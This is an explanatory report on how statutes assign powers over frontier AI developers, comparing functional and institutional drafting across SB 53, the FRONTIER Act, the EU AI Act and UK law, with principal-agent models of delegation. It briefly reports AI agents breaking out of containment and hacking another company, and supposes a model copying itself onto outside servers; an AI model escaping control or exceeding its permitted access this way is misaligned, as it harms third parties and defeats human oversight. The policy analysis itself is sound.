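# Defining powers over frontier AI by task or by agency

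## What it means to define a power by task or by agency

A grant of power is the legal text that lets a public body do something to others, such as demand documents from a company or stop a product's release. Legislatures are now writing such grants for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. Each grant delegates decisions to another body within limits the legislature sets.

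A drafter can define a power by task or by agency. Functional specification defines the power by a task, such as receiving and investigating accident reports, without naming who will hold it. A governor may choose the holder later, or the statute may list criteria the holder must meet. Institutional specification gives a named agency a remit, often a broad one such as protecting the public from dangerous AI systems, and the agency then works out its own tasks. The choice affects who can act when a model turns out to be dangerous and who must explain a failure to act.

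### Frontier models, developers and the powers over them

Lawmakers have not agreed on how to decide whether a model counts as "frontier". Most early definitions rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the same figure, and its final version added a training cost of more than $100 million. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission can also classify models below that threshold.

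Compute is easy to measure and tends to rise with capability, but it is only a proxy. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) points out that better algorithms let developers build highly capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. Drafters have therefore let agencies adjust the criteria, but the discretion they left, meaning the agency's range of lawful choices, has varied widely. The executive order gave the Department of Commerce wide discretion by telling it to choose the technical conditions itself. SB 1047 would have given California's Government Operations Agency narrow discretion, letting it change only the compute figures in the definition.

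A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of these developers in the United States at five to ten.

Governments can exercise three main kinds of power over these companies. One is monitoring, which means gathering information through registration, reports, inspection and testing. Monitoring makes up most of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the Act as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

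Licensing makes an activity unlawful without prior official permission. Nuclear power is the usual comparison, since a plant needs an operating licence for its particular site and is then inspected continuously. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model but does not need a licence or any other approval.

Enforcement means making a party comply, through orders, penalties or prosecution. It includes emergency orders, which temporarily halt or restrict a model after a finding of urgent danger. Different bodies can monitor and enforce. In California, according to Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law*, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, while the attorney general handles civil penalties. A legislature therefore has to decide separately who holds each power, and it can name an agency for one while leaving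 the holder of another undecided.

### The four parts of a grant

Each of these powers has a holder, an act that the holder may perform, people or companies subject to it, and conditions under which it applies. In SB 53, for example, the California Legislature required the Office of Emergency Services to set up a mechanism for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". The Office is the holder, and receiving reports is the act. Frontier developers are the companies subject to the rule, and they must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

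In functional specification, a drafter states what act the power covers but not who holds it. In institutional specification, the drafter names the holder, and readers must infer the acts from its remit. Neither method settles who is subject to the power or on what conditions, and either of those parts can fail even when the act and the holder are clear.

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's position that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says reportable events include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. The California Assembly's analysis of the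 bill described catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A serious intrusion into another company's computers can fall well outside both descriptions. It was clear which office was to receive reports, but the developer had no duty to send one, and giving the power to a different office would not have changed that.

### Accountability

Whether a power has a clear holder matters most after something has gone wrong, when someone has to be held accountable. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is narrower than the common use of the word for any kind of good government. The actor, such as the head of an agency, has to explain and justify their actions. The forum, such as a legislative committee, a court or an auditor, can ask questions and reach a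 judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

Bovens included the possibility of consequences in the definition because without it the actor is only volunteering information. Consequences can be formal, like a fine or a veto, or informal, like a ruined reputation. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman who exposes mismanagement usually cannot punish anyone, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency.

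On this definition, transparency is not enough. The Office of Emergency Services must begin issuing annual anonymised reports on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These reports supply information that a forum needs, but the Office has to defend its handling of the incidents only if somebody questions it.

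Bovens described a "problem of many hands," in which outsiders struggle to identify who should answer for a decision because several people or bodies contributed to it. A legislature invites this problem when it defines a task without fixing who holds it. Bovens also considered accountability to courts the least ambiguous type, because courts judge conduct against detailed legal standards and specific responsibilities. A broad remit gives a court few such standards or responsibilities to apply. Functional specification therefore tends to leave unclear who the actor is, while institutional specification tends to leave unclear what the actor was supposed to do.

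### One duty drafted three ways

A short exercise makes the difference easier to see. Suppose a legislature wants the government to learn of serious AI incidents and respond to them, and has defined "serious AI incident" elsewhere in the bill. A functional version might read:

> A frontier developer shall report every serious AI incident, within 15 days of discovering it, to the public body that the Governor designates. That body shall investigate each report and, within 30 days, publish its decision on what action to take.

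An institutional version, with an invented agency, might read:

> The Office of AI Safety shall protect the public against serious harm from frontier models. It may require frontier developers to supply any information it considers necessary for this purpose.

A mixed version names the agency and also spells out the task:

> A frontier developer shall report every serious AI incident to the Office of AI Safety within 15 days of discovering it. The Office shall investigate each report and, within 30 days, publish its decision on what action to take.

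Now suppose that a developer reports that one of its models has copied itself onto outside servers, and two months pass without a reply.

Under the functional text, the answer depends on whether the Governor has designated a body. If so, that body has missed a 30-day deadline and must explain why. If not, the developer has nowhere to send the report and no body holds the task, which is a gap. Legislators can then question only the Governor, who can point out that the statute set no date for the designation. If the text instead assigned the task by criteria, such as to "the agency with the most relevant expertise", two agencies could both claim it, which is an overlap, or each could insist that the other was the better fit.

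Under the institutional text, the director of the Office is clearly the person who must appear before the committee. But the director has a good defence if the Office put its investigators on other work or never made a rule about incident reports, because the remit allows both. Legislators can still cut the budget or call for a resignation, but a court would find it harder to identify a duty that the Office had broken.

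Under the mixed text, the director can use neither excuse, since the director holds the task and has missed the deadline. This version is also the most rigid of the three, because the legislature has to pass another statute if the Office turns out to be poor at investigations or 30 days proves too short. None of the three penalizes a developer that never files a report. A penalty would require a separate grant of enforcement power, with its own holder.

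A statute can define a power by agency in one clause and by task in the next, and SB 53 may do so within a single reporting scheme. Developers report ordinary incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. For incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or injury, Davis Wright Tremaine describes a faster duty to report to "appropriate authorities", while Brookings describes a duty to report to the same Office within 24 hours. If the law firm's account is right, a developer facing an emergency has to work out which authority to notify.

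### The same words in financial supervision

"Institutional" and "functional" are familiar terms in financial regulation, where they mean something else. In October 2008 the Group of Thirty, a private body of central bankers, financiers and economists, published *The Structure of Financial Supervision*, which sorts the supervisory systems of 17 jurisdictions into four models. The report distinguishes two kinds of oversight throughout. "Safety and soundness" oversight concerns whether a firm stays solvent, and "conduct of business" oversight concerns whether it deals fairly with customers.

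| Model | What decides which supervisor covers a business | Examples in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | The firm's legal status, such as bank, broker-dealer or insurer | China, Mexico |
| Functional | The kind of business the firm is doing, whatever its legal status | Italy, France |
| Integrated | Nothing, because one supervisor covers every sector and both kinds of oversight | United Kingdom, Germany |
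| Twin peaks | The objective: one supervisor for safety and soundness, another for conduct of business | Australia, Netherlands |

In all four models the supervisors are already known, and the labels describe how firms or activities are divided among them. Italy had a "functional" system in 2008 because it divided finance by activity, but each activity had a standing supervisor: the Bank of Italy for banking, CONSOB for securities markets and ISVAP for insurance. In the sense that matters for AI statutes, those are institutional grants, because the holder is fixed. In their older, financial sense, the labels describe what a supervisor covers, not whether the law names one.

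The Group of Thirty noted that even within finance, officials sometimes applied both terms to the same national system, because the two models become hard to tell apart once regulators let a firm expand into new lines of business. In China, for instance, an insurance company might offer what was traditionally a banking product, and the insurance and banking commissions then had to decide which of them should regulate it. Naming an agency does not prevent such disputes when a firm's business no longer fits the categories in the law.

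The Group of Thirty concluded that no supervisory model had proved clearly superior. It based that finding on documents and interviews with practitioners and officials, and every regulator interviewed said it was confident it could meet its mandate under its existing structure. The finding is therefore better evidence of how supervisors saw their systems than of how well those systems worked.

### Developer, model or use

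A separate debate is about whether AI rules should apply to the company that develops a model, the model itself, or the ways people use it. That choice determines who is subject to a power, and a legislature can make it without deciding who holds the power. One position in the debate is called "entity-based regulation", which can again cause confusion because the "entity" is the regulated company, not the agency that regulates it.

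Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules should mainly target the developer. They first object that compute thresholds are a weak basis for model-based rules. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many larger frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in SB 1047. Some dangers also come from a developer's conduct rather than from the properties of any model. A company might guard an algorithmic secret badly and lose it to a foreign government, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

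They object to use-based rules because users can rarely detect flaws that arise in training, such as a tendency to deceive, and because the rules apply very broadly. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because the platform's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks more than drugmakers. A drug that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve drugs product by product. A bank's failings can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight, so regulators watch the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative trigger covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on relevant research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that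 much in the current one.

A company might try to escape such a rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators can already look through corporate structures, and evasion would be easy to spot among so few frontier firms. The harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, made by companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading firms would still need rules of their own, but they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. The argument for regulating developers therefore depends on the assumption that the worst risks stay with a handful of large companies.

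The proposal works with either way of defining a power. Its sample text specifies which developers are covered, and disclosures could go "to the public, the government, and/or other appropriate parties". A legislature that adopted the $1 billion trigger would still have to decide whether to name the body that receives the disclosures or to describe the task and leave the choice of body for later.

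## How laws and bills name the holder of a power

Once a legislature has decided which developers to cover, its drafters must name who will hold power over them. Some drafters write a full section that sets up an agency, while others add half a sentence to a list of definitions. The wording affects how soon the holder can start work, who can replace it, and whether anyone else can step in if it fails.

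### An office created in a definition

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It would set federal rules for developers' safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would do most of the work. The bill creates this new post in paragraph 21 of its definitions, which gives the title and adds "who shall be appointed by the Secretary".

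None of the bill's nine sections is an establishment section, where a legislature usually sets up an office, places it in a department and settles its staff and budget. The definition therefore has to serve that purpose as well as fix what the word means in the rest of the text. The bill sets no term of office, no qualifications and no deadline for the Secretary of Commerce to fill the post.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a new Under Secretary who would write the Act's rules, receive incident reports and registrations, and license the private bodies that assess developers, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, and could raise, but not lower, the thresholds that decide which models and companies the Act covers.

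Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for IVOs, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is significant. The same deadline applies to two confidential reporting channels. If the Secretary took four months to make an appointment, the new officer would have about two months left to hire staff, propose the rules, take public comments and issue final versions.

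Another weak point is that the bill authorises no funding for the office. The Under Secretary must charge large developers a registration fee, but only to cover the cost of running the register. Congress could still fund the office through its annual spending bills, so the office's size would depend on those later decisions.

The bill also divides powers between two officials in the same department. Only the Secretary may issue an emergency order, and must consult the Under Secretary first but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it directly to the Secretary within 72 hours. Developers' incident reports go to the Under Secretary, who must review them but has no express duty to pass them on. A competent department would no doubt pass on an alarming report anyway, but if it failed to, each official could cite the bill to argue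 that the other should have acted.

One provision lets the Under Secretary both raise an objection and rule on it. Developers may black out parts of the assessment reports they publish. The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general may object that a developer has hidden too much, and the Under Secretary then rules on the objection.

A precise list of duties can still leave a gap. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary, but no official has the task of hearing from an employee who knows, long before any incident occurs, that a company is ignoring its own safety framework.

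### The June draft and the November revision

Obernolte and Trahan started with a much fuller discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, in June 2026. It would have given much of the same work to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing unit of the Commerce Department. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted that Congress has never formally authorised CAISI.

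The draft also defined its main official, by reference to a separate section setting up the office. That section would have amended the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to add CAISI. The Secretary of Commerce would have had 60 days to establish the centre and another three months to appoint its director. FedScoop reported authorised funding of $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029.

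| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Main official | Director of CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Where the text creates the office | Its own section, added to a 2020 law | Paragraph 21 of the definitions |
| Who appoints the official | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce |
| Time limit for the appointment | Three months after the centre opens | None |
| Authorised funding | $100 million a year for three years | None |

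The June text combined both ways of defining a power. It gave CAISI broad purposes, such as to "measure and mitigate national security risks related to artificial intelligence", and a long list of duties for its director. Most of those duties involved no compulsion. The director would evaluate models, write voluntary guidelines, develop ways to detect synthetic content and meet agencies and companies twice a year. The binding rules for developers and IVOs came in later sections.

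Other bills on the same subject have also given their offices a section of their own, so the July bill's shortcut was not standard practice. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a House committee bill dated 16 June, would likewise amend the 2020 law to establish an AI centre. S. 5616, a Senate bill before the previous U.S. Congress, established an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in its first operative section and covered oversight of frontier models in the next.

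Trahan has since moved back towards a fuller design. On 19 November 2026 she released a section-by-section summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, which would create an Office of AI Security with a Senate-confirmed head. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), she had not released the full text by 29 November. The summary doesn't settle whether the new office would have a budget, or whether its head would gain the Secretary's power to halt a model.

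Senate confirmation would add a forum in Bovens's sense, because senators could question a nominee in public and refuse the appointment. Under the June and July texts, the Secretary chooses alone. The Senate already confirms under secretaries of commerce. But a 180-day deadline for new rules would be even harder to meet if the Senate spent half of it considering the nominee.

The revision would also change what states can do. The July bill would stop them from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Under the November summary, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explained, more protective state laws would survive, so state officials could keep powers that overlap with those of the federal office. The July bill already lets a state attorney general opt in to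 receive reports and sue for penalties.

### An office defined as a function

The European Union's AI Act defines its main supervisor of frontier models, the "AI Office", as a function of the European Commission. Under Article 3(47), that function is to contribute to the implementation, monitoring and supervision of AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The article adds that every reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission.

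The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of January 2024, inside the directorate-general that handles digital policy. The Office has a head and staff but no legal personality separate from the Commission, so when the Act assigns the Office a task, it legally assigns that task to the Commission.

Two later articles follow the same approach. Article 64 requires the Commission to develop the Union's AI expertise "through the AI Office". Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office but keeps its power to organise itself.

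Despite the word "function", the AI Act grants these powers to an institution, because it names the Commission as their holder. The Commission can still arrange its own staff as it chooses. It could rename the AI Office, split it or move it to another directorate-general, and keep its powers over developers without a new law.

The July FRONTIER bill would give powers to the Under Secretary as a separate officer, and it names no substitute. If the Secretary never filled the post, someone would have to find another legal basis for issuing the rules. A vacancy at the head of the AI Office doesn't cause this problem, because the Commission still holds every power.

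The European design makes it harder to hold individual officials accountable. The people who know most about a particular model work in the AI Office, but the Commission as a whole is responsible for supervising it. The European Parliament can question the responsible commissioner, and a developer can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts, but neither route leads directly to the official who read the developer's test results and judged them acceptable. Outsiders could know which institution was responsible and still struggle to tell which of the many people inside it should answer for a decision, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands.

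### Tasks fixed and the holder chosen later

The AI Act leaves each member state to choose its national supervisors rather than naming them. Article 70 requires each state to establish or designate at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems that are already on sale or in use. A notifying authority approves and oversees the bodies that test certain high-risk systems before they reach the market.

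This is functional specification in the full sense, because the EU legislature defined the tasks and left 27 governments to choose the holders. A government can give both tasks to one body or divide them among several, and can pick an existing regulator or create a new one.

The Act limits that choice. The authorities must act independently and without bias. Governments must give them enough money and staff, including people who understand AI technology, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. Each government must also tell the Commission which authorities it has chosen and what each one does, and make one of them the single point of contact. Outsiders therefore know where to go even when a country divides the work among ten regulators.

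One article of the regulation leaves open who holds the power, but in Article 74 the legislature largely made that choice itself for some uses of AI. The article normally puts the national financial supervisor in charge of supervising high-risk systems used by banks and other financial firms. For systems used in areas such as law enforcement and border control, it directs governments to the data protection authority or another body that meets the same standards of independence.

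Article 70 also avoids the worst flaw in the functional incident-reporting text of the previous section, which set no date for the Governor's designation. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, which several governments missed. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a member state that misses the deadline, but it can't appoint a national authority itself, so the task may have no holder in that country until the government acts.

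The FRONTIER Act also contains a small functional grant. A developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must report it within 24 hours to "a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction". The developer has to work out which agency qualifies. Federal investigators and local police might both have jurisdiction over an attack on a hospital's computers, and the developer would comply by telling either one. Developers therefore don't have to find the single correct agency in an emergency, but the agency best able to respond might not hear about the danger.

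The rules for IVOs are also functional, but the holders are private. The bill names no organisation. Any body that meets the conditions on independence and competence can apply for a licence, and each very large developer then hires a licensed body. An IVO may subdelegate parts of an assessment to a subcontractor but remains fully responsible for the result.

### Powers given to "the Secretary of State"

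British statutes usually give a minister's powers to "the Secretary of State" without saying which one. The Interpretation Act 1978 defines the phrase as any of the Crown's principal secretaries of state. In law, the technology secretary and the home secretary can therefore both exercise such a power, as can any other secretary of state, but in practice the prime minister decides who does.

A government can reorganise itself without amending every statute if the statutes give powers to "the Secretary of State" and not to a named department. For example, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives "the Secretary of State" power to block or impose conditions on takeovers that threaten national security. The Act already affects AI companies, since AI is one of the sectors scrutinised most closely under it. The business department ran the system at first. In 2023 the government moved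 the unit in charge to the Cabinet Office, and Parliament did not have to rewrite the Act's tests for intervention.

American drafters usually tie a power to one department. In the FRONTIER Act, "Secretary" means the Secretary of Commerce. If a later president wanted the Department of Energy to issue emergency orders, Congress would normally have to change the law.

The British wording is institutional, because the holder must be a secretary of state, but it doesn't specify the department, so a developer reading the statute can't tell which one to call. Parliament can always question the minister currently in charge, but if the power has been transferred, that minister may have to defend decisions that another department made.

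The UK's AI Security Institute operates without any grant of power. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. It tests frontier models with the cooperation of their developers. It can publish its findings and advise ministers, but it can't compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

Parliament could change that without naming the institute. English courts have accepted since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) that civil servants may normally exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name. If an Act allowed "the Secretary of State" to inspect frontier models, officials at the institute could do so immediately. The Act would not stop the government from giving the work to a different team just as quickly.

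### A body named before its powers

In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", "super intelligence" being his preferred term for AI. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) carried a November White House statement that he had formally established it. The statement mentioned a report on AI risks, but Trump had commissioned the report from a separate body, his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

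A president can create a task force inside the executive branch, choose its leader and tell federal officials to cooperate with it, but cannot give it new legal power over private companies without Congress. To demand a developer's test results or stop a release, the task force would need a power that Congress had already granted, either to the president or to an agency working with it.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, the administration's main AI security order, does not fill this gap. It directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government early access to their models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the framework is voluntary and that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

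The Force could still matter through its influence on agencies that do have powers. The Associated Press also reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that staff at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The report did not identify the office as the Force. If the account is right, the centre's legal place in the Commerce Department no longer shows who directs its work, and a congressional committee could question the acting director without reaching the person who gives the instructions.

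Congress could give a White House office a firmer basis. Representative Tom Barrett introduced a bill on 9 October that would create a US Office of Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Threats. According to MeriTalk's *Barrett Introduces Bill to Create Federal AI Oversight Office*, the office would have a Cabinet-level head and five deputies, all subject to Senate confirmation. Each deputy would be responsible for an area such as national security or the workforce. The head would advise the president, coordinate agencies, monitor risks and testify regularly before Congress.

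Barrett's design provides far more accountability than a presidential announcement, because it specifies who leads the office and requires that person to answer questions. But the office could not compel a developer to act through advising, coordinating and monitoring alone, so Congress could pass a bill with six confirmed officials and still leave it to another agency to stop a dangerous release.

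### Who would monitor, approve and halt

Bills that apply to developers put different departments in charge. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Under their bill, the Commerce Department would write the rules and the National Security Agency (NSA) would examine models before release, as MeriTalk reported. A developer could generally deploy a model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed the review deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

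The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would put the Department of Energy in charge of evaluating advanced AI. The Secretary of Energy would have to set up an evaluation programme within 90 days. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over information that could include a model's code, training data and weights (the numerical values it learns in training). A company that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

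*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced a further proposal on 19 November. The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still an outline, so it cannot yet show which official would hold a power or what words would limit it.

None of these proposals is law. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan may advance her revision without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November, but the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

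| Proposal | Who would monitor | Who would approve a release | Who could halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with IVOs for the largest developers | Nobody, although large developers must register | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | NSA in effect, unless the government misses its deadline | No separate halt power in MeriTalk's account |
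| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Secretary of Energy | Nobody case by case, but developers must take part in the evaluation programme | No emergency order, but daily penalties for deploying without complying |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline only | Outline only | Outline only |

The approval column covers different kinds of requirement. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before operating a frontier model, but no official judges whether the model is safe enough to release. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA's view of the model can hold up the release. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill falls between the two. It makes cooperation a condition of deployment but does not require a favourable verdict.

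If Congress passed more than one of these bills, the powers they grant could conflict. Suppose the NSA recommended changes to a model because it could help someone build a biological weapon, and the developer refused to make them. The American AI Security Act would generally keep the model off the market. According to Trahan's office, however, the July FRONTIER Act makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency order the only way any federal actor can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could argue that the NSA had no power to block the model, and a court would have to decide which grant prevailed unless Congress had written a rule for the conflict.

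## Why a legislature would choose one or the other

Rival bills in Congress would give similar work to the NSA, the Department of Energy or a new under secretary of commerce. Political scientists and economists usually explain such choices as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here, the legislature) relies on an agent (the agency) to act on its behalf. The agency's staff know more about the subject than legislators do, and they may have different goals.

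*Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), a survey of this research, notes that the core problem arises only when officials both know more than legislators and have different goals. If officials shared the legislature's goals, they would use their knowledge as legislators wished, and if legislators knew as much as the officials, they could write exact instructions and check that the officials followed them. With frontier AI, both conditions probably hold. Few legislators could say which test best shows whether a model can help build a biological weapon, and the officials who could say may be more lenient or more cautious than the majority that gave them the job.

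### How an agency can drift

Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, describe the danger as "bureaucratic drift", an agency's ability to make policies that differ from those the legislature intended. They draw a triangle whose corners are the policies that the House, the Senate and the president each like best. The new law is meant to produce a policy inside the triangle, but the agency can instead choose the point in the triangle closest to its own wishes. The three will never all agree to reverse that choice, because any move to another point inside the triangle leaves at least one of them worse off.

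Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act expecting strict minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the Under Secretary then wrote lenient ones. The House and Senate might both vote to tighten them, but a president who preferred the lenient version could veto the change.

In Epstein and O'Halloran's account, Congress gives an agency discretion up to the point where the expected harm from drift outweighs the benefit of the agency's knowledge. They do not conclude that Congress should write every detail itself. Detailed lawmaking has also failed. In the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, Congress specified import duties so precisely that officials had little discretion left, but legislators largely let the affected industries work out the numbers.

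### The basic calculation

A similar, simple model shows where that point lies. The model places possible outcomes on a line from very strict regulation of AI to very lenient, with the legislature's preferred outcome at 0. The legislature's loss is the square of the outcome's distance from 0, so large misses are much worse than small ones. After the law passes, an unforeseen event, such as a new training method, shifts the outcome by a random amount w, which has an average of zero and a variance (a measure of spread) of s².

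If the legislature fixes the policy in the statute, it has to act before it knows w, so its best choice is to aim at 0. The outcome is then w, and the expected loss is the average of w², which is s².

If the legislature delegates, the agency sees w before it sets the policy, so it can cancel the shift. But the agency aims at the outcome it prefers, which is at distance a from the legislature's. It sets the policy at a − w and the event adds w, so the outcome is a and the legislature's loss is a².

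The legislature should therefore delegate when a² is smaller than s², accepting a predictable bias to avoid an unpredictable error. If s² is 0.33 and the agency is 0.4 away from the legislature, delegating produces a loss of 0.16, about half the loss from fixing the policy in the statute. Delegation stops being worthwhile once the agency is more than about 0.57 away.

Frontier AI changes quickly, which makes s² large and favours broad grants. But under what Gersen calls the ally principle, legislators give less discretion to officials who disagree with them. From January, a Democratic Congress will write laws for a Republican administration to carry out. If the principle holds, Congress will offer the Secretary of Commerce less discretion than the July FRONTIER bill did, or will demand more say over who holds the power. Trahan's proposal for a Senate-confirmed head fits the second prediction,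 although one proposal is weak evidence.

### When someone else picks the holder later

The model can also cover a functional grant, whose holder is chosen after the law passes. This extension and its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the positions of the bodies that might get the power have an average of m and a variance of v. The average square of a random quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance, so the expected loss from leaving the choice open is m² + v.

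| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature fixes the policy itself | s² | 0.33 |
| Named agency at 0.4 | 0.4² | 0.16 |
| Holder chosen later, with m = 0.2 and v = 0.15 | 0.2² + 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Named agency after drifting to 0.5 | 0.5² | 0.25 |

Naming the agency still gives the legislature a smaller expected loss, even though the body chosen later is closer to it on average, at 0.2 instead of 0.4. The open choice might fall on a body with extreme views, and because the loss is the square of the distance, that possibility raises the expected loss sharply. If the named agency later drifts to 0.5, however, the legislature's loss rises to 0.25, and it would have done better to leave the choice open. The two options give the same expected loss when the named agency is at about 0.44.

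In practice, v depends mostly on who chooses the holder. A legislature that trusts the governor can expect a holder it likes, while one that expects a hostile governor should assume a larger m as well. A legislature can also reduce v by restricting the choice, as the EU did when it required national AI supervisors to be independent and technically competent. If nobody ever chooses a holder, no official adjusts the policy to events, and the loss is again at least 0.33.

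Naming an agency doesn't remove the uncertainty either, because a new president usually appoints a new head. The Commerce Department's AI centre began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and has had two more names under President Trump. In the example, a variance of just 0.03 in the named agency's future position would eliminate its advantage over the open choice.

The model's weakest assumption for frontier AI is that the agency sees what has happened and can fully correct for it. Developers often understand a new AI model long before any official has tested it. If the agency leaves uncertainty with a variance of r uncorrected, the legislature's expected loss from delegating is a² + r. An agency at 0.4 is then worth having only if r is below 0.17, which means its staff must remove about half of the original uncertainty. An agency that cannot demand information from developers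 may not manage that, so the value of a licensing or emergency power depends partly on the agency's power to monitor developers.

The squared cost is also doubtful, because it treats an agency that is too strict as just as bad as one that is too lenient by the same amount. A legislator who fears a catastrophe would prefer an agency that errs toward strictness, while one who fears losing an industry to another country would prefer one that errs toward leniency. The two could therefore want different agencies even if they agreed on every number in the table.

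### Who will bother to learn

The basic model also assumes the agency already has expertise. Gersen describes later research in which officials decide how much to invest in learning, and they invest most when new information could change their decision. One result is that officials who disagree with the legislature may have more reason to invest in expertise. Contrary to the ally principle, a legislature therefore sometimes does better with an agency that isn't its closest ally.

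A functional grant could weaken this incentive, because an agency that may never receive the power has little reason to hire expensive AI engineers. But Gersen suggests that if Congress leaves it unclear which of several agencies has authority, each might build up expertise in the hope of claiming it.

Agencies do not always want more authority, and Gersen gives two examples. The Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco. An agency might avoid frontier AI for similar reasons, since the work would be controversial and the regulated companies are rich. A legislature that wants an agency to start hiring soon therefore has good reason to name the one responsible.

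### One task or many

An agency with a broad remit has to divide its effort among many tasks. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why it might neglect some of them. If the principal rewards measurable results, the agent moves effort away from tasks that are hard to measure and towards those that are easier to measure. Larger rewards make the neglect worse. The principal can respond by weakening the rewards, or by separating the tasks so that nobody has to choose between them.

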